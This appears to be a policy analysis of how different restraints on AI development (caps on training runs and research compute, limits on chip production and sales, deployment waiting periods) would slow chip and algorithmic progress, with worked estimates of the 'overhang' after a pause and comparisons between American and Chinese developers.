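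Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much faster algorithmic efficiency would have to grow. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so if AI doubled the pace of capability growth while training compute kept growing at its old rate, efficiency must have grown more than twice as fast as before. If efficiency used to provide half of capability growth, it must now grow three times as fast, and if it used to provide two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast.

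Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and experiment compute matter about equally, so progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. To double or triple that progress without more experiment compute, AI would have to multiply the researchers' work by four to nine. She raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold gain, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

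Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic would hardly have kept its experiment compute fixed. A company whose researchers produce ideas faster has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a similar model, which he takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in algorithms ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

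Labor here includes work by people and AI systems. If labor and compute grow in proportion, labor provides 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%. Multiplying METR's figure of 80% by labor's 55% gives AI assistance a share of about 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. Evidence of how much research compute Anthropic added is not public, so this is an argument about what a sensible company would do.

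In both models, labor and compute can partly replace each other, so more labor always helps, even without more chips. But a team with a thousand good ideas and only enough chips to test ten would gain little from more ideas. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It equals one in Tadepalli's formula, and the table compares this with a σ of 0.5, keeping the same weights. All figures are multiples of the starting level.

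| Research labor | Research compute | Progress if σ = 1 | Progress if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Before AI speeds up the researchers, halving research compute slows progress by about 30% under either value of σ. After a tenfold increase in labor, the choice of σ matters much more. If researchers cannot do without experiments, halving their compute cancels nearly all the benefit of the extra labor. In that case, even unlimited labor could speed up progress only 2.2-fold with the original amount of compute.

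With a σ of 0.5, Cotra's estimate that efficiency is growing 2.5 to 3 times as fast would be impossible if Anthropic had added no research compute, but quite possible if it added a lot, as Tadepalli expects. So the acceleration does not show how strictly compute limits research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing artificial training data all use large amounts of it.

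Better algorithms can also make up for a lack of chips, because the same hardware can then run more AI researchers. Davidson explains that many models summarize this feedback loop with a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last when r is above one, while progress slows as good ideas get harder to find when r is below one.

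If r were high enough, algorithmic progress would then accelerate even under a restraint on chips. But past estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing, and gains that depend on scale inflate those estimates. With fixed hardware, r would be lower, though Davidson thinks only slightly. Outsiders can't calculate it well, so he asks AI companies to publish how their new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale.

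The size of the largest permitted training run also affects how many experiments a company can run with its research compute. Suppose a company has 10^27 operations a year for research and wants to test ideas in runs a tenth as large as its best model's. It can run 100 tests a year if the best model takes 10^26 operations, but only 33 if the best model takes three times as many. If a restraint stops training runs from growing but leaves research compute alone, the tests don't need more compute each year, and algorithms could improve faster than they would with the same research compute and no restraint.

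### Revenue, users and unreleased models

Companies pay for the compute used in experiments with sales revenue and investors' money. In *Dylan Patel* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel discuss why OpenAI and Anthropic may control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. The two companies earn more from each chip than others can, so they can outbid them for more chips. Revenue would then affect both how much progress is made and which company makes it. If a restraint on sales covered only one company, its rivals could buy the chips it could no longer afford, whereas a restraint on all companies would be more likely to reduce total spending on chips.

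A company can benefit from a new model without releasing it. Anthropic's three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 have capability scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. Its best public model, Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. At the rate those three models improved, the November model is about two months ahead of Fable 5.2. Anthropic already uses the November model internally, so it can speed up research before customers have access to it. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI also has unreleased models far more powerful than its public ones.

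A rule against releasing new models would therefore leave the research loop intact. If it applied to every company, it would also do limited damage to revenue, because customers could not buy a better model elsewhere and developers could go on selling the ones they had. Revenue might grow more slowly, and investors who had paid for the promise of better products could lose patience. A two-month lead shows that a company can go without releases for a short while, but not how long Anthropic could pay for research on the present scale with nothing new to sell.

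A ban on selling access to any model would be much more serious, because it would cut off current income. It would also free the chips that serve customers, which a company could then use for experiments. Algorithms might improve faster for a few months, until the company could no longer pay for the chips.

The case that progress depends on users' data is weaker. Conversations with chatbots show developers what people ask for and where models fail, and Stein-Perlman counts them among the feedback loops. But the gains from data that Patel and Han measured did not come from customers. In 2019 developers could use a public collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025 they had far larger collections from the whole web, and used trained models to pick out the most useful text. They could have done most of this collecting and filtering without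 users of their own.

Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on tasks that developers build themselves, and Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments. Customers may still help indirectly, because a company that sees its coding tool fail on a certain kind of program learns which tasks to build next. A ban on use would remove this feedback, but researchers could replace some of it by testing the models on their own work.

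### Chinese developers with fewer chips

Since 2022, American export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to Nvidia's best chips, giving them a strong reason to find algorithms that need less computation. DeepSeek is the best-known example. According to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

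DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were calculating, so the slow connections mattered less. They used less precise arithmetic, which is faster. They also designed the model so that only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, were active for each token. The first method is most valuable to a company with slow connections, but the other two save money for any developer, including American ones.

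It is hard to say how much of this the shortage caused. Developers elsewhere had built models with mostly inactive parameters years before the controls, to save money. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that V3 was about as cheap as the usual fall in costs would predict, since it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older. Amodei favors export controls and runs a competitor, but he is right to compare V3's cost with the trend. When efficiency improves several-fold every year, a cheap new model is not by itself evidence that scarcity made developers more inventive.

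The shortage has also held Chinese developers back, and more efficient algorithms had not fully made up for it by 2025. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. The company's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), acknowledges that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computation to train it.

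In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American company may have about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Because research speed rises less than proportionally with computing power, Parrack suggests that the company-level advantage could make American research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to the square root of 3.5, which is consistent with the formulas of Cotra and Tadepalli.

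Parrack puts the American lead over China in research at only a few months, though the gap should keep widening if American research were really almost twice as fast. Chinese developers can narrow it by training their models on the outputs of American ones and by reading published research. Parrack warns that they or their government could also steal finished models or algorithmic secrets. Their progress therefore depends on American computing power as well as their own, much as late entrants to chip making learned from Taiwan and Japan.

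Chinese developers have therefore shown how well algorithms can advance when chips are scarce in one country but plentiful in another. If a restraint limited compute for experiments everywhere, no developer could copy from a rival that still had plenty, and algorithmic progress would probably slow more than it has in China.

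## How much each kind of restraint slows the inputs

A simple example shows how much a restraint would slow progress in chips under Wright's law. Suppose factories have doubled their output every year and made one million chips last year. They made half a million the year before, a quarter of a million the year before that, and so on, so their total experience is about two million chips. If output keeps doubling, they will make two, four and eight million more over the next three years, which brings their experience to 16 million, or three doublings. If a restraint freezes output at last year's level, they will make only three million more and reach five million, or about 1.3 doublings. If production stops, their experience stays at two million.

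At a learning rate of 20%, three doublings of cumulative production cut the cost of a chip to 51% of its present level. The cost falls to 74% under the freeze and doesn't change under the halt. The freeze reduces chip production over the three years to about a fifth of what it would have been, but factories still get 44% of the doublings.

Chips would also get cheaper for reasons unrelated to their own production. If computing power per dollar grows by 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost of a given amount of computing power falls by about a third each year. Experience that doubles every year accounts for a fall of 20%, and a fall of 16% a year from other causes would account for the rest. Experience would then account for slightly more than half of the progress, close to the roughly equal split between experience and other causes in American war production.

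| Chip output over three years | Doublings of experience | Cost from experience alone | Cost with the exogenous trend | Gain in computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling | 3 | 51% | 30% | 3.3-fold |
| Frozen | 1.3 | 74% | 44% | 2.3-fold |
| Stopped | 0 | 100% | 59% | 1.7-fold |

The last row gives the cost of the first chips after production restarts, assuming factories have forgotten nothing. The results also depend heavily on the learning rate. With a rate of 10%, and a faster exogenous trend to keep the total at 49% a year, the remaining gain would be 2.8-fold under a freeze and 2.4-fold under a halt. With a rate of 30%, it would be 1.8-fold under a freeze and only 1.1-fold under a halt.

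### The 32,000-fold forecast

The LessWrong commenter who forecast a 32,000-fold jump after a three-year pause multiplied three gains. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card ran AI models four times as well as the 3090, so three more generations in three years would give 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Algorithms would improve by at least as much, for another factor of 64. The largest training runs had been tripling in size every year, but the commenter assumed, more cautiously, that spending on them would only double every year, for a factor of 8. Multiplied together, the three gains come to 32,768.

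This calculation assumes the pause affects none of the three gains. Suppose instead that it halves the number of doublings in chips and in algorithms. A 64-fold gain in each is six doublings, so three remain, which is an 8-fold gain. If spending on the largest run also stays flat, the combined jump is 8 × 8, or 64-fold.

At more recent rates, chips would improve 3.3-fold and algorithms 216-fold in three years. If spending on the largest run grew as fast as worldwide spending on AI chips, it would rise 4.7-fold. The table shows the jump under both sets of figures.

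| Progress lost in chips | Progress lost in algorithms | Spending | Jump with the commenter's figures | Jump with recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Keeps growing | 32,768 | 3,400 |
| None | None | Flat | 4,096 | 715 |
| Half | Half | Keeps growing | 512 | 127 |
| Half | Half | Flat | 64 | 27 |
| Three-quarters | A quarter | Flat | 64 | 76 |
| A quarter | Three-quarters | Flat | 64 | 9 |

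With recent figures, the size of the jump depends heavily on which of the two inputs slows down, because algorithms are improving much faster than chips. A restraint that slowed chips a lot and algorithms a little would leave a jump eight times as large as one that did the reverse. In the commenter's version, it makes no difference which input slows down.

On either set of figures, the jump after a three-year pause would be worth about 1.2 years of ordinary progress. On the commenter's figures, the jump is 64-fold, and better chips, better algorithms and more spending together multiply the effective size of the largest training run by 32 a year. On the recent figures, the jump is 27-fold and the yearly gain is 15-fold. Developers who used up the whole overhang would therefore still be about 1.8 years behind where they would have been without the pause.

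In his September essay, Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making models safe. On these assumptions, a three-year pause would provide that time. But after it ended, more than a year's worth of progress would happen very quickly, and researchers would have little chance to study the intermediate models.

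The weakest assumption behind the 27-fold figure is that spending stays flat. Investors might withhold money during the pause and invest it as soon as the pause ended. A developer could also enlarge its biggest run without buying more chips. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero puts final training runs at about 10% of a company's research and development computing power, though this rests mostly on one estimate for one company in one year. A company willing to stop its experiments for a few months could therefore make its largest run up to ten times bigger, which would raise the jump to as much as 270-fold.

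The calculation also assumes that inputs slow down on the first day of the pause. This is unrealistic for chips, because factories take a long time to build and Nvidia has committed to purchases from its suppliers far in advance. If chips kept improving at the old rate for two years and at half that rate in the third, the jump would be 40-fold. However, the calculation overstates the jump by assuming that developers can use everything at once, since a much larger run would probably fail a few times before it worked.

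### Limits on training and on research

A cap on the size of training runs does not restrict chip sales or most research. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks is a small voluntary example. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay, with research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. By that estimate, Anthropic would make up more than 90% of the lost time, which is close to the full catch-up claimed in the overhang objection.

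A longer cap might slow the inputs more. Calero points out that training models to reason would not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, no matter how much computing power researchers had used to search for a method.

Amodei's main proposal for slowing research, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is legislation that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving AI. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

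Lifland estimates from his model that this would delay an AI system able to take over AI research by about two months, and one able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. For the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, he estimates delays of about two weeks for the first system and four weeks for the second, if the company keeps it up. A two-week wait therefore has a much larger effect than a six-week delay to one training run, because it recurs with each new model and slows research, since researchers always work with slightly older assistants.

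A company can still sell the new model during a waiting period of this kind, so revenue and chip orders could keep growing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a longer version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

Larsen and Dean would limit the computing power a company uses for research. In their example, research's share of the company's total computing power falls from 64% to 19%. By Tadepalli's formula, the company's research would then run at about 58% of its former speed. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think such a cap slows progress immediately while waiting periods slow it more in the long run, and would ideally combine the two.

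In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its chips among research, safety work and customers. In Gan's baseline, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the same cut leaves research at 54% of its old speed. Both figures depend on the amount of research labor staying the same. But AI systems now do some of that labor, and Larsen and Dean count the compute that runs them as research. If AI systems did nearly all the work and slowed in proportion to the cut, research would fall to about 30% of its old speed.

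A cap that limits research to a share of a company's computing power still lets research grow as the company adds chips. In Gan's scenario, total computing power doubles every six months, so research capped at 19% would regain its pre-cap computing power after ten and a half months. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration in which AI systems drive their own improvement) by about a year.

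Their plan is also meant to keep the chips in use, by increasing the computing power that serves customers 2.7-fold. This would support demand for chips, and therefore the experience and research that improve them, but only if customers want that much more AI. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between uses, and notes that demand has historically exceeded the company's capacity. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it may end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which could happen with a data center built for training.

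To sell 2.7 times as much, the company may have to cut its prices. If the price elasticity of demand is one, the price falls by 63% and revenue stays the same. If the elasticity is two, revenue rises by 64%. If it is one half, the price falls by 86% and revenue by 63%, and the company would have far less reason to buy more chips. Much of the present demand for compute depends on research. Gan cites one leading AI company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on compute went to uses other than serving paying customers.

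The cap would also limit learning from customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of all computing power used for queries that later feed back into training falls from about 2% to 1%, even though the company serves customers far more. Customers' spending would therefore still pay for chips, but developers would learn less from customers' use about how to improve their models.

### Limits on chip production and on use

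A limit on chip production would affect both inputs, because researchers need chips for their experiments. The table shows estimates of what would be available after three years of each restraint. The estimates start from gains of 3.3-fold in chips and 216-fold in algorithms, and use Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for research compute. For limits on production, they use the example of yearly doubling and assume that research gets a constant share of all chips ever made. Research labor does not change. The last column is the jump in the effective size of a training run that costs the same as before.

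| Restraint for three years | Gain in chips | Gain in algorithms | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3-fold | 216-fold | 715-fold |
| Cap on training runs | 3.3-fold | 216-fold | 715-fold |
| Research cut from 64% to 19% of compute | 3.3-fold | 22-fold | 74-fold |
| Chip output frozen | 2.3-fold | 75-fold | 170-fold |
| Chip output stopped | 1.7-fold | 33-fold | 56-fold |
| Research cut and chip output stopped | 1.7-fold | 7.5-fold | 13-fold |

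These figures are only illustrative because they depend on several uncertain rates, but the ranking of the restraints is more reliable. A cap on training runs slows the inputs least, and it would be wrong to assume that it slows progress in general.

 The three restraints that reduce research compute or chip output all leave a smaller jump.

If labor is unchanged, only the combination in the last row leaves a smaller jump than the 27-fold one that follows from losing half the progress in both inputs. If AI systems did nearly all the research labor and slowed in proportion to their computing power, the research cut alone would leave a jump of about 16-fold.

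Limits on chip production take time to work because developers keep using the many chips already made. After one year of frozen output, there would be 75% as many chips as without the restraint, and research would run at 88% of its unrestrained speed. After three years, those figures would be 31% and 59%.

Another LessWrong commenter preferred limits on chip factories because, if a government delays a large factory by five years, its owner cannot make up the lost time the way a programmer can. Calero opposes such limits because they would do overwhelming damage elsewhere. Fewer chips would mean less computing power for every purpose, including low-risk scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

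A limit on use affects the inputs mainly through money, so the table has no row for it. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example stopped serving customers and gave the freed 19% of its computing power to research, Tadepalli's formula implies a temporary speed-up of about 12%. If all AI companies later ran short of money and stopped increasing their chip orders, and nobody else bought the chips, the effect would eventually resemble that of frozen output.

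Calero proposes a tax on AI use that rises with a model's capability, mainly to slow job losses. He accepts that the tax would also slow progress by reducing revenue, but considers this an indirect way to control capabilities. If the tax were too high, customers would switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those customers would still need chips, so a high tax could cut AI companies' revenue more than it cut demand for chips.

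### Enforcement when inputs keep improving

A growing overhang can make a restraint harder to enforce. Calero argues that as the overhang grows, more countries and companies can afford to break the rule, and each would gain more by doing so. Suppose governments forbid models above a certain capability level, and training a model just above it costs $1 billion when the rule begins. If chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, training that model costs $112 million after one year and $1.4 million after three. If the restraint removes half of this progress, it still costs $37 million after three years. Far fewer groups could pay $37 million than $1.4 million, so slowing the inputs makes the rule easier to enforce.

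Calero thinks governments would eventually have to relax the restraint or restrict the inputs themselves. Restricting chips is at least practical. Carlsmith notes that the most advanced chips depend on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, and run in large data centers that use a lot of power. Research on algorithms is less conspicuous. A government could probably enforce a ban on it within its own borders, as governments already do for some biological and chemical weapons research, but would find it much harder to confirm that a rival had no secret program. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out every such program frightening in itself.

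He calculates how soon a group that ignored a pause could catch up with the leader through better algorithms alone. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, as estimated in 2024, a group with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. At the more recent rate of a sixfold improvement each year, the times fall to about 15 months and two and a half years.

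Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause that reduces research and the computing power for experiments. The group breaking the rules would also have few chips to experiment with. By Tadepalli's formula, a group with the same staff but a tenth of the computing power would do research at about 35% of the speed, which would stretch 15 months to about three and a half years. This assumes the group finds its own improvements. If researchers elsewhere kept publishing theirs, the group could catch up much sooner.

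Limits on computing power therefore also help to limit algorithms, but someone has to check how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on research, even a waiting period, needs such checks, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. Larsen and Dean think strong audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of its computing power, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, and its research would run about 16% faster than it would at 15%.

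Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could probably prevent the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, but doubts that it could do so for decades. He suggests tightening the limits as algorithms improve. A ceiling on training compute would have to fall by a factor of six each year to keep capability constant at the recent rate of algorithmic progress, or by a factor of about 2.4 if the restraint halved that rate.

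### Short pauses, long pauses and rising ceilings

Calero expects a six-month pause to have no effect on the progress of chips and algorithms. He thinks a five-year limit on research compute would slow hardware progress by weakening demand. The example of frozen output fits this view. A one-year freeze leaves factories with 58% of the doublings of experience they would otherwise have had, a five-year freeze 36%, and a ten-year freeze 26%.

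He adds that a shortage of computing power would make an overhang smaller, since demand for chips would stay above supply. The opposite seems true for chip quality. If buyers still want every chip that factories can make, production and research continue, and better chips are available when the restraint ends.

The total overhang grows with the length of a pause, even though inputs slow down more in a longer one. Suppose again that algorithms improve at half their usual rate, and that chips improve at their usual rate for two years and at half that rate afterwards. With flat spending, the jump when the pause ends is less than fourfold after one year, 40-fold after three and about 360-fold after five. Suddenly ending a long pause is therefore more dangerous than suddenly ending a short one, although the long pause gives more time.

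A ceiling that rises during the restraint avoids much of this overhang. Leicht describes pacing as flattening the curve of AI progress. If a restraint halves the rate of progress in chips and algorithms, the effective size of a training run at constant cost grows about threefold a year. A ceiling that rises at the same rate creates no overhang. If the ceiling only doubles each year, the overhang after three years is 3.3-fold, compared with 27-fold for a complete pause.

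Slowing the inputs therefore lets governments slow AI further without building up an overhang. If nothing slowed the inputs, the ceiling would have to rise ninefold a year to prevent an overhang.

### Restraint by one country

The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, according to Parrack, so an American restraint covers much more of the activity that improves the inputs than a Chinese one. A rough illustration ignores all other countries and assumes that chip purchases follow the same ratio. If the endogenous share of chip progress is 56%, as in the example of yearly doubling, chips would improve at about half their usual rate without American demand and at 94% of that rate without Chinese demand.

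In practice, foreign buyers would take some of the chips that American companies no longer wanted, and chip makers would keep learning. Export controls limit how many of these chips could go to China. Amodei wants to keep the controls for strategic reasons, but they would also make an American restraint on use more effective at slowing improvements in chips. They would not stop Huawei from improving its own chips.

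Most American proposals would not reduce the use of AI. Parrack wants companies to limit research while continuing to serve customers, and argues that the United States has a large enough lead in computing power to do this. If China put half its AI computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for other uses. Demand for chips would hold up under such a policy, so chips would keep improving for both countries.

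Progress in algorithms would slow in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in China, where developers learn from American models and research. If half of China's progress in algorithms came from American work, and American research slowed to 58% of its usual speed, Chinese progress would slow to 79%. If Chinese developers depended less on American work, they would slow down less and catch up sooner.

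Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would therefore use an American pause to seek an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.
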